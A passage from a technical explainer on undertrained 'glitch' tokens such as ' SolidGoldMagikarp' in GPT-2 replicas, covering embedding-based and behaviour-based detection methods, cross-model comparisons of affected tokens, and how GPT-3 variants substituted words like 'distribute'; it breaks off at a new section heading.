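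Other unusual bytes are less safe to use as references. The bytes 241 and 242 appear only in characters that the Unicode standard has not yet assigned, but Land and Bartolo warn that such characters do turn up on web pages. They found that the tab and the carriage return look untrained in OpenAI's GPT-2, but a replica's training text may contain many of them, so it is safer to test these tokens for undertraining than to use them as references.

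Thirteen rows are enough. Averaging *m* reference rows leaves their shared push, of length *s*, as it is and shrinks the random part left over from the starting values from about 0.55 to 0.55/√*m*. The cosine similarity between another absent row and the average is then about

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{(s^2 + 0.55^2)\,(s^2 + 0.55^2/m)}}$$

For a push of length 1, this gives 0.77 with one reference row, 0.866 with 13 and 0.873 with 47. More rows would hardly help, because only the random part of the token being tested remains.

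Replicas with a vocabulary padded to 50,304 entries offer 47 more reference rows, numbered 50257 to 50303, on three conditions:

- The published file must still contain them. Anyone who converts a model to the standard GPT-2 format may cut the table back to 50,257 rows.
- The training program must have included them in the softmax. If it left them out, they never got the push that absent tokens get and are no use for comparison.
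- Nobody may have used them since. *gpt2-124m-fineweb* comes in a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat, which uses rows 50257 to 50260 as markers for the parts of a conversation. The base file has all 47 reference rows, but the chat file has at most 43.

The thirteen byte tokens can be used to check the padding. If the padding rows went through the same training as the byte rows, the averages of the two groups should point in the same direction.

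### The procedure step by step

For a tied replica of GPT-2, the whole search looks like this:

1. Load the base model, not a fine-tuned version, and confirm that it has only one embedding table.
2. Subtract the centroid of the 50,257 real tokens from every row, and keep a copy of the original table.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of reference rows. It should be clearly higher than between random pairs of tokens. If it isn't, the training run may have been too short for a shared direction to emerge.
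4. Average the reference rows and compute each token's cosine distance from the average, in both versions of the table. For a reference token, leave its own row out of the average, because otherwise it will look closer than it should.
5. Set aside the unreachable tokens and partial characters. Keep their distances in a separate list, since they may well be untrained.
6. Run the three prompts on the remaining tokens and record *P<sub>i</sub>* for each.

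Land and Bartolo limit the last step to 2% of the vocabulary to save computing time, but the limit is unnecessary for a model as small as GPT-2. The three prompts total roughly 400 tokens for each vocabulary entry, so testing the whole vocabulary means processing about 20 million tokens. *gpt2-124m-fineweb* was trained at 135,000 tokens per second on a single graphics card, and at that speed the full test would take about two and a half minutes. It also shows how many ordinary tokens fail, which is useful for a replica that may be poor at copying in general.

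In an untied replica, such as Thomas's first models, the norm of the input embeddings is a weak indicator after a short run, because those of absent tokens have lost at most about half their length. The cosine distance between output embeddings still works. Anyone who saved the model's starting values can also test exactly whether a token was absent, by comparing the direction of its input embedding before and after training. Weight decay shortens an absent token's embedding without changing its direction, apart from rounding errors, while even a few exposures would change the direction slightly.

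### False alarms and misses

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, a forum post, shows how a plausible indicator can go wrong. It looks for the tokens described in the previous section that a model can never pick as its first choice, because their rows lie inside the cloud formed by the others. Such a row *u*<sub>0</sub> is a weighted average of other rows, with positive weights *a<sub>j</sub>* that add up to 1, so for any hidden state *h*,

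$$h \cdot u_0 = \sum_j a_j\,(h \cdot u_j) \le \max_j\,(h \cdot u_j)$$

Checking directly which of GPT-J's 50,257 embeddings, each with 4,096 dimensions, lie inside the cloud was too hard for the software tried in the post. The post instead sampled 3 million random directions and recorded which embedding extended furthest in each. If all tokens were equally likely to be furthest, each would be furthest about 60 times. In a control run with random embeddings, every token was furthest at least 16 times. In GPT-J, 510 tokens were never furthest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 more of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had judged truly weird.

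But the 510 tokens also included 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks that GPT-J produces all the time. The proof is sound, but the experiment doesn't meet its assumptions. Real hidden states are not random directions, and GPT-J adds a separate bias to each logit, which the proof leaves out. GPT-J also has separate input and output tables, while the post uses the formula for a tied model. The method finds 64% of the weird tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, but five out of six tokens it flags are not on that list.

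GPT-2's built-in bias for each token has a similar weakness, because the very negative values that McCormick describes are not confined to rare tokens. The bias is useful for a first look because it needs no reference rows, but a list of the tokens with the most negative values will include many well-trained ones.

The prompts also produce false alarms. Some tokens appear only as input, so the model never learns to predict them. Land and Bartolo give the example of the marker that opens a text in AI21's Jamba model. The indicators show that it was well trained, yet Jamba never gives it a probability above about 1 in 100 million. A model strongly biased toward English may also translate a foreign token instead of repeating it.

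The strictness of the repetition test also has a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 22,026 tokens failed at least one of Tang and colleagues' three tests, and 11,733 of those failed the repetition test, which required an exact match. That is still about 21 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, although they tested only the top 2%.

A search for short embeddings can also miss glitch tokens. Lennart Finke found a clear example in 2025 in gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released that year. A group of unused tokens had very low norms, as expected. But many odd tokens, including Abkhaz words and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had norms of about 195 to 214, not far below the highest in the table (247, for " accordingly"). Ranking tokens from smallest norm to largest would put these near the bottom of the list.

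These tokens probably did occur in training, though rarely. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary, to translate 49 of the Chinese ones, four times each. It translated 18 correctly all four times and failed all four times on 19. The tokens' high norms also suggest that the models trained on at least some of them, since weight decay should have shrunk the embeddings of tokens that never appeared. It is unclear why a few exposures would leave such long embeddings. In a GPT-2 replica, then, a token can be too rare for the model to handle properly and still have an embedding nothing like an untrained token's.

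*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* instead looks for patterns in the whole output table of gpt-oss-120B using singular value decomposition, which breaks the table down into its main directions and gives every token a score on each. A ranking based on these scores brought up 植物百科通 (token 137606), a glitch token already well known among Chinese, Japanese and Korean users. This shows that the method can find glitch tokens, but one rediscovered token isn't enough to estimate how many others it would miss.

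### Searching by behaviour

Newer methods use the model's behaviour to decide which tokens to test next. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the beginning of the answer up to the opening quotation mark, and measure the entropy of the prediction that follows:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

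Entropy is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. In all ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal tokens.

Measuring the entropy of every token would mean running the model on every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The search starts from one token and finds its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It then calculates how the entropy would change with a small shift in the starting token's embedding, and uses this gradient to estimate the entropy of each neighbour *t*:

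$$\hat H(t) = H(t_c) + \nabla H(t_c) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_c})$$

Here *t<sub>c</sub>* is the current token. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one whose measured entropy is highest. The estimate is accurate only for tokens close to *t<sub>c</sub>*, and the search got worse when Wu and colleagues let it consider more neighbours at once. A token counts as a glitch token if the model's top prediction is wrong for all three repetition prompts.

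Wu and colleagues compared the number of glitch tokens each method finds in its first 1,000 and 2,000 tests.

| Model | Tests | Land and Bartolo's ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2,000 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 1,000 | 554 | 612 |
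| Average of ten models | 2,000 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchHunter, which Li et al. introduced in 2024, groups similar embeddings and tests the groups. It found only 83 glitch tokens on average in 2,000 tests. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's ranking, about 11%, is much smaller than its lead over GlitchHunter, and the ranking sometimes does better.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to the older method. Wu and colleagues describe it as a search for small norms, but Land and Bartolo recommend the norm only for untied models. Two of the ten models are Gemma 2 models, which are tied. If Wu and colleagues also ranked those models' tokens by norm, they used an indicator that Land and Bartolo advise against for tied models.

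None of the ten models has GPT-2's vocabulary, and GlitchMiner's main advantage is that it needs fewer tests, which matters little when testing a model's whole vocabulary takes only minutes. A search for high entropy could also miss tokens that a model gets confidently wrong, because its entropy on them is low. These could include the best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT reliably replaced with "distribute".

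## Do models that share GPT-2's vocabulary have the same undertrained tokens?

Models that share GPT-2's vocabulary have only some of the same undertrained tokens. Every model tested has trouble with fragments left over from merging, such as " externalToEVA". Complete strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" are undertrained in some models but apparently not in others. Differences in training text are the most likely reason, although the models also differ in size, weight tying and optimiser settings. Nobody appears to have published a count of undertrained tokens for a GPT-2 replica trained on OpenWebText or FineWeb, so any answer for replicas is an inference from other models.

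### Counts from four models

Land and Bartolo tested four models with GPT-2's vocabulary, prompting each to repeat the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained.

| Model | Parameters | Embeddings | Confirmed, of 999 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | tied | 49 | "InstoreAndOnline", "reportprint", " externalToEVA" |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | tied | 67 | "InstoreAndOnline", " RandomRedditor", "embedreportprint" |
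| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | untied | 103 | "DragonMagazine", " TheNitrome", " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | untied | 200 | " attRot", " externalToEVA", " SolidGoldMagikarp" |

"Fishing for Magikarp" suggests that Phi-2 and GPT-J have more undertrained tokens because their training text was less like the text used to train the tokenizer. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it, since GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL differ by 18 undertrained tokens even though both were trained on WebText.

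Two other model families in the same survey also show a roughly fourfold gap in confirmed tokens, like the one between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. Google's Gemma 2B has 3,161 and Gemma 7B has 800, while Cohere's Command R has 306 and the larger Command R+ has 75. In both families the larger model has fewer confirmed tokens, but GPT-J has the most of the four models in the table and is also the largest. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-J's count.

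### A natural experiment with another vocabulary

The GPT-NeoX vocabulary allows a cleaner comparison. EleutherAI built it from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained both GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same collection. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo with nearly the same vocabulary but on different text. EleutherAI also trained GPT-J on the Pile, but with OpenAI's vocabulary.

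| Model | Source of vocabulary | Training text | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the Pile | the Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | the Pile | the Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | the Pile | other text | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-J 6B | OpenAI's text | the Pile | 200 of 999 |

Pythia and OLMo are about the same size and both have untied embeddings, but OLMo, which was trained on different text, has 13 times as many confirmed undertrained tokens. GPT-J is also similar to Pythia in size, has untied embeddings, and was trained on the same collection, but it uses a different vocabulary and has 14 times as many. In both comparisons, the model with far more undertrained tokens is the one whose vocabulary doesn't match its training text. Land and Bartolo likewise conclude from their whole survey that models that reuse a large vocabulary and train from scratch on different text are among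 the worst affected. A GPT-2 replica trained on FineWeb is one such model.

Weight decay may explain part of the difference between Pythia and OLMo. It shrinks the input embeddings of absent tokens almost to zero in OLMo v1.7 but not in Pythia, so these tokens could cause more problems in OLMo. But OLMo's token counts show that the tokens with the smallest embeddings were rare in its training text.

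The examples suggest which tokens are undertrained only with certain training data. For Pythia and GPT-NeoX, the survey lists "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". OLMo's list also includes "FFIRMED", but it has "medscimonit" as well, which probably comes from the web address of the journal *Medical Science Monitor* and isn't an obvious fragment of anything longer. Unlike the fragments, a string like "medscimonit" is rare only if the training data leaves out its source.

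Two models with the same vocabulary can still split text differently. OLMo's vocabulary has over 200 tokens, made of spaces and line breaks, that its tokenizer no longer produces, although many of them occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in version 0.14 of a widely used tokenizer program. A replica trained with one version and tested with another could have the same problem.

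### Fragments and complete strings in GPT-2

GPT-2's undertrained tokens seem to divide in the same way. All five distinct examples in the table for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL are fragments. For example, "InstoreAndOnline" is part of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", and " RandomRedditor" is part of " RandomRedditorWithNo". Land and Bartolo chose their examples by hand, so this could be a coincidence.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up to their first post, provides better evidence. They ranked all tokens in each of three models by distance from the centroid and published both ends of each list. One end of each list contains several bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, so the untrained tokens must be at that end. The table shows the other tokens there.

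| Model | Part of the list | Single bytes | Fragments | Complete strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 nearest | 18 | "quickShip", " externalToEVA", " TheNitrome" | none |
| GPT-2 XL | 20 farthest | 15 | "rawdownload", "reportprint", "embedreportprint", " RandomRedditor", " TheNitrome" | none |
| GPT-J | 19 nearest | 10 | "embedreportprint", "oreAndOnline", "StreamerBot", "GoldMagikarp" | " attRot", "EStreamFrame", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "PsyNetMessage", " Adinida" |

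In both GPT-2 models, every undertrained token longer than a byte is a fragment, while in GPT-J more than half are complete strings. Merging alone doesn't make complete strings rare, so the simplest explanation is that WebText still contained many of these strings and GPT-J's training text did not.

The undertrained single-byte tokens differ as well. Twelve of the 18 in GPT-2 small are control characters, including the carriage return, while none of the 10 in GPT-J are. This suggests that control characters occurred in GPT-J's training text.

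The other end of GPT-2 small's list supports this reading. "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable" all come from the same hidden code of online shop pages. "quickShip" is 1.53 from the centroid, among the invalid bytes, while "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable" are 5.23 and 5.00 away, among the farthest tokens. In a tied model, training pushes all absent tokens in the same direction, so if WebText had contained none of this code, all three should have ended up close together. The two distant tokens probably did occur in WebText, though perhaps not often. "natureconservancy" is also far away, at 5.12, and GPT-2 has evidently memorised image addresses from the Nature Conservancy's website.

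This may also explain the two groups that Nanda found among the tokens rarest in OpenWebText. The tokens close to the centroid would be missing from WebText too, while the distant ones would have appeared in it.

### Did WebText contain SolidGoldMagikarp?

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 XL. The string never occurs in OpenWebText. If it did occur in WebText, a replica trained on OpenWebText should be worse at repeating it than OpenAI's GPT-2. Nobody seems to have tested this inference, and GPT-2's result has other possible explanations.

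We know that WebText contained some strings that OpenWebText lacks. Besides "assetsadobe", discussed earlier, the forum post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* gives two examples, "cffffcc" and "EStream". Neither token occurs in OpenWebText, so GPT-2 must have learned how to continue them elsewhere. It nearly always continues "cffffcc" with "00", which makes part of a colour code for yellow text in the game World of Warcraft. It always continued "EStream" as "EStreamControl", a name the post traced to a programming library for the games platform Steam.

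A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post found a GitHub leaderboard of Reddit counters. " SolidGoldMagikarp" could have reached WebText through a page like that one if someone had linked to it on Reddit before 2018 and the link had received at least 3 karma. Nobody has shown that this happened.

GPT-2's result might also be an artifact of the test. Land and Bartolo prompted only the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked most like untrained ones, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" may not have been among them. Its absence would itself suggest that it had received some training. Or GPT-2 may have only just passed the test and still be bad at repeating the token.

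Tying is a more serious alternative. Suppose some share *a* of the prompt token's embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* survives all the layers, so that the final hidden state is *h* = *a* *e<sub>i</sub>* + *r*, where *r* is everything else. With tied embeddings, the token's logit is then

$$z_i = a\,|e_i|^2 + r \cdot e_i$$

For positive *a*, the first term raises the logit of the token in the prompt, even if the model has never trained on it. GPT-J lacks this mechanism because its embeddings are untied. A comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up also suggests that untied embeddings make it harder for GPT-J to repeat rare tokens.

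However, GPT-2 fails on " TheNitrome" and " RandomRedditor" even though its embeddings are tied, so tying could explain the result only if it helped with " SolidGoldMagikarp" but not with these fragments. Exposure in WebText is a simpler explanation, because the complete name may have occurred there, while the fragments almost never occur on their own anywhere.

The five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small could largely settle whether WebText contained " SolidGoldMagikarp". They use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, and they trained on text without the string. If all five fail to repeat it and OpenAI's GPT-2 small succeeds, WebText probably contained it. If the copies repeat it as well as OpenAI's model does, GPT-2's success is not evidence that WebText contained it.

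### The same tokens at opposite ends

Even when two models have the same untrained tokens, those tokens can be in very different places relative to the models' other tokens. Token 125 is a good example because it stands for a byte that never occurs in valid UTF-8 and is on all three of Rumbelow and Watkins's lists.

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Distance of token 125 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
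| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.33 | 1.81 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL share a training corpus and both tie their input and output embeddings, but the token is unusually close to the centroid in one and unusually far from it in the other. " TheNitrome" shows the same reversal, with a distance of 1.54 in GPT-2 small and 3.32 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are common words such as " It", " That" and " There".

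Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the anomalous embeddings stayed near their starting values, which differed between the models. This could be right for GPT-J but is less convincing for GPT-2, which ties its input and output embeddings, so that even the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data keep changing throughout training. Different optimiser settings could explain the difference between the models.

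The relation between a token's frequency and its embedding length doesn't reliably hold across models either. In GPT-2 small, tokens that the model rarely predicts tend to have longer output embeddings, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Lopardo and colleagues found almost the opposite in a tied OLMo-1B after 20 billion training tokens, where embeddings got longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shorter for very common tokens. A typical FineWeb replica trains on half as many tokens, so it may resemble this early OLMo checkpoint more than OpenAI's finished model.

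### A repetition test on three models

Rumbelow and Watkins also checked whether the three models could repeat anomalous tokens. Each prompt showed three strings copied exactly ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215"), then gave the model a token to copy. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, with 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits as baselines.

| Model | Anomalous tokens | Words | Nonsense strings |
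|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |

GPT-2 small and GPT-J repeat about the same share of anomalous tokens, but GPT-2 small also fails to repeat 18% of ordinary words, so some of its failures may be unrelated to training exposure. GPT-J repeats every ordinary word and nonsense string but fails on four in five anomalous tokens, so its problem is clearly with those tokens.

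Rumbelow and Watkins propose that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, because GPT-2 XL, where the anomalous tokens are far from the centroid, repeats them best. With only three models, other explanations fit equally well. GPT-2 XL is a better copier than GPT-2 small, and it probably trained on text with more of these strings than GPT-J did. The choice of tokens may also favour GPT-2 XL. The search for them began with tokens near the cluster centres in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and if "GPT-2" there meant the small model, the test partly consists of tokens that already looked odd in the other two models.

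GPT-2 XL's good score seems at odds with Land and Bartolo's counts, where it has more confirmed undertrained tokens than GPT-2 Medium. But Rumbelow and Watkins counted exact copies, while Land and Bartolo counted tokens that never reached 1% probability. A larger model may copy more tokens correctly but also give less probability to the ones it gets wrong.

Model size can change other effects too. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports that "ertodd", a fragment of " petertodd", consistently dominates the smallest GPT-2's output, typically turning it towards cryptocurrency spam, but rarely does so in the largest model.

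### Separating tying from training text

In the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-J and Phi-2, the tied models are also the ones trained on WebText, so the counts can't show how much of the difference comes from tying and how much from the training text.

Tying has a large effect on the embeddings themselves. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the embeddings of unseen tokens during training with AdamW. With a weight decay of 0.1, the embeddings shrank towards zero in an untied model, but their length stayed near 1 in a tied one. It also stayed near 1 in an untied model without decay. The released model OLMoE-1B-7B, which is untied, shows the same pattern. It has 251 near-zero embeddings, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of these embeddings, 250 had almost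 the same length, about three trillionths.

They also searched 291 published models for ordinary, usable tokens whose input embeddings had a length below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones, which included GPT-2 small, medium and large. Phi-2 is untied but also had none, although Land and Bartolo confirmed 103 undertrained tokens in it. Perhaps Phi-2's training run didn't decay the embeddings enough, or the tokens occurred a few times in its training data. A model can therefore fail on many tokens without having any near-zero input embeddings.

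Testing GPT-Neo would help show whether GPT-J's high count comes from its training text or its untied embeddings. GPT-Neo has GPT-2's vocabulary and, like GPT-J, was trained on the Pile, but its 2.7-billion-parameter version ties its input and output embeddings. Land and Bartolo's published table doesn't include it. If the same test confirmed about 200 undertrained tokens in GPT-Neo, the training text would be the likely reason for GPT-J's high count. A count of 50 to 70 would point to the untied embeddings.

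Lopardo and colleagues compared the whole embedding tables of GPT-Neo 2.7B and the untied Pythia 2.8B, but gave no results for rare tokens. After the best linear mapping, GPT-Neo's table had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with Pythia's output table and 0.51 with its input table, the same pattern as in the tied OLMo model.

Optimiser settings differ even among tied replicas. submarat applied a weight decay of 0.1 to every matrix, including the shared embedding table, while Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained their GPT-2 replicas with no decay on the embeddings. The embeddings of absent tokens should be more alike in submarat's model, since decay gradually erases their random starting values. So two replicas could have the same absent tokens but differ in how easily an embedding-based search finds them.

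### What people have measured in replicas

The closest thing to a direct measurement on an OpenWebText replica is *GPT2 is unigram-ist* (2024), a blog post about Stanford's small and medium models. It asks how well the output embeddings encode each token's overall frequency. The method is to find a single vector *x* that, when the model treats it as a final hidden state, gives every token a probability close to its frequency *f*:

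$$\text{softmax}(Ux) \approx f$$

Here *U* is the table of output embeddings. The fit worked well for most tokens in the medium model, but the rarest all got roughly the same probability, which was too high. The rarest tokens also clumped together in a plot of the embedding table's main directions, as the theory predicts for tokens that hardly ever appear.

This is useful evidence that undertrained tokens in a replica have something in common, but it doesn't identify which tokens are undertrained. The frequencies came from about a billion tokens, roughly a ninth of OpenWebText, so a token missing from the sample could still occur elsewhere in the corpus. The method may also cause part of the overestimate, because a least-squares fit tends to pull extreme values towards the average. The post includes no repetition test and doesn't mention " SolidGoldMagikarp".

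In the medium model, the fit also made one common token look rare. The end-of-text token makes up about 1 in 10,000 tokens in the sample, but the fit estimated its frequency at about 1 in 100 million. A search based on output embeddings might therefore flag it as undertrained.

The post also tracked the mismatch between the fitted and actual frequencies as the models trained. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

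| Training steps | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.78 | 11.42 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 400,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 100 steps, or about 52 million tokens at the batch size assumed earlier. A FineWeb replica with 10 billion training tokens trains for about 19,000 steps, so its embeddings should also encode frequency fairly well. But this measure mostly reflects common tokens, so it doesn't show how well a short run separates absent tokens from rare ones.

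The published results for FineWeb replicas measure overall performance. submarat reports loss and benchmark scores, and Thomas compares loss and how well the models follow instructions after further training. Liu and colleagues trained 14 models on FineWeb-Edu with the same padded vocabulary as many GPT-2 replicas, but the models use a different architecture, Mamba-2, either alone or mixed with ordinary attention layers. Liu and colleagues used the padding entries as their unseen tokens and did not publish a list of undertrained text tokens.

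Results for OpenAI's GPT-2 suggest what to look for in a FineWeb replica. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a forum post, compares GPT-2's behaviour on a token with the number of OpenWebText archives that contain it. Some tokens begin to glitch when that number falls below about 15. For example, " practition" (13 archives) and "ortunately" (14) glitch, while " volunte" (34) and " behavi" (65) mostly don't. The threshold is loose and based on a few fragments.

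If a token needs a certain number of exposures, it should have to be more frequent in the training text of a replica with a short training run. By the lower guess for GPT-2's training length, " practition" had about 140 exposures and still glitches. At their OpenWebText rates, counting one occurrence per archive, " volunte" and " behavi" would get about 38 and 72 exposures in 10 billion tokens. Both could then glitch in a FineWeb replica even though GPT-2 handles them. If a token's share of the text matters more than its total exposures, the two tokens should cause no more trouble than they do in GPT-2.

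## Which SolidGoldMagikarp findings depend on the particular model?

Most of the well-known findings about " SolidGoldMagikarp" depend on the particular model. A retrained GPT-2 should also fail on tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training text, because this failure comes from how such models learn. But which tokens those are, what the model writes in their place and where their embeddings lie can all change with the training text, the random starting weights or later training.

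### Failing to repeat a token

The most general finding is that a model may be unable to repeat a token that was very rare in its training text. The affected tokens depend on that text, which is probably why Land and Bartolo could confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

How a model fails on a glitch token depends on its later training. The insults and evasions came from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Rumbelow and Watkins gave the same requests to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had no such training. These models almost never repeated the glitch tokens, but this is weak evidence of a glitch because they often don't follow instructions. Their replies were blander than GPT-3's and mostly apologetic, though GPT-2 XL sometimes wrote things like "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world."

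Such replies are easy to overinterpret. One commenter gave text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language and asked for a sentence in it. The model wrote a boast about being a powerful being. When the commenter sent the same prompt without any tokens, the model described itself as a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose, so the wording of the prompt was enough to produce the grand tone.

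The ChatGPT results also lasted only a short time. On 14 February 2023, nine days after their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Anyone can repeat a test on a GPT-2 replica years later, because its weights are a fixed file.

### Why "distribute"?

ChatGPT's substitution of "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" involved meaning as well as copying. When a commenter asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with the token, it listed "disperse", "allocate", "circulate" and other words close in meaning to "distribute" but unrelated to the Reddit user of that name. For " gmaxwell", it listed cryptocurrency terms, which fit the Bitcoin developer who uses that name, so it had evidently learned something about that token from its training text.

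A forum post, *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct*, uses these substitutes to work out which OpenAI models were related. OpenAI offered several base models, trained only to predict text, and "instruct" models made by training those further. The post prompts each instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", picks a token to which the model assigns a high probability at the start of its answer, and checks that token's probability in each of five base models.

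| Instruct model | Favoured token | Probability | In the suspected base model | Highest in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24% | 0.30% (ada) | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65% | 0.46% (babbage) | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 12% | 2.8% (curie) | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | 32% (code-davinci-002) | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.8% | 33% (code-davinci-002) | 0.06% |

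The matches for curie and code-davinci-002 are convincing, since the suspected base model gives the token hundreds of times the probability that any other base model does. The match for ada is weak, since the ratio is only 1.5. The post shows no control with an ordinary word, so text-ada-001 and ada might both give "Re" a high probability for reasons unrelated to glitch tokens. Two more instruct models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, matched none of the five.

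The last two rows also show an effect of further training. The base model, code-davinci-002, gives almost equal probability to the tokens "dis" and "dist", which begin "disperse" and "distribute". Both instruct models descend from it, but one outputs "disperse" and the other "distribute". Instruction training therefore determined which of the base model's two options each one produces.

Rumbelow and Watkins found that many glitch tokens made GPT-3's answers vary from run to run at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and should give the same answer each time. Near ties between the most probable tokens may explain this. In code-davinci-002, the logits of "dis" and "dist" differ by only about 0.02, so small rounding differences on OpenAI's servers could be enough to change which one the model picks. If so, the variation depends on the hardware and software as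 much as on the token.

The post suggests that the substitutes may come from the random starting values of the embeddings. An untrained token's embedding might happen to lie near that of "distribute", and a different seed would then give a different word. The matches don't prove this. An instruct model inherits all of its base model's trained weights, so the matches could also come from the training text or the order in which the model saw it.

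In a tied replica of GPT-2, the embeddings of absent tokens share one large component, so the model should respond to many of them in similar ways and may not have a separate substitute for each. The substitute for a token can also vary within a single model. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These look like garbled spellings of " davidjl", while "distribute" shares neither spelling nor meaning with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

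### Gods in one model, Bitcoin in another

The token " petertodd" can have very different associations in different models. When commenters asked text-davinci-003 for stories about " petertodd" and its fragment "ertodd", the model wrote about gods or siblings, often two of them, both called Leilan (" Leilan" is another of the 374 problem tokens). The smallest GPT-2 instead tends to produce cryptocurrency spam when given "ertodd". GPT-2's association is the accurate one, because the name belongs to a Bitcoin developer.

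The embedding of " petertodd" also differs between models. It is the 74th closest to the centroid in GPT-J but at a fairly average distance in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, so its distance doesn't suggest that it is untrained in those two models. The difference is most likely because WebText contained the name more often than GPT-J's training text did. The name occurs in 29 archives of OpenWebText, so the training data of a replica trained on that corpus should include it too, and the replica would be more likely to associate it with Bitcoin than with gods.

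These distances cannot explain GPT-3's stories, because a token's position in GPT-J or GPT-2 does not indicate its position in GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI has not published.

### "newcom"

Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta, an instruction-trained GPT-3, to repeat each of 133 tokens, using twelve versions of the request. They estimated that about 15% of the many thousands of replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token (22315) that the models repeat without trouble when asked. "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also kept appearing, though much less often.

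All four tokens look like BPE merge fragments, from "newcomer", "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer". BPE accounts for the tokens themselves, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 wrote them so often. One commenter suggested that they came from stemming, which cuts the endings off words to build search indexes. But stemming doesn't remove the beginning of a word, so it can't turn "arsenal" into "senal".

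GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of this behaviour. Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that it came from the way GPT-3 embeds its tokens, perhaps because " newcom" has a privileged position there. Instruction training is an equally good explanation, since davinci-instruct-beta was the only one of the three models to have received it. The fingerprint test slightly supports instruction training, because the token that davinci-instruct-beta favoured for " SolidGoldMagikarp" had a probability of 23% in that model and less than 0.1% in every base model, including davinci. Running the same requests on a GPT-3 base model would have helped to separate the two explanations.

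In either case, a replica of GPT-2 has the token " newcom" because it uses the same vocabulary, but there is no reason to expect the replica to write it in place of other tokens.

### Hubness, or why the same tokens are near everything

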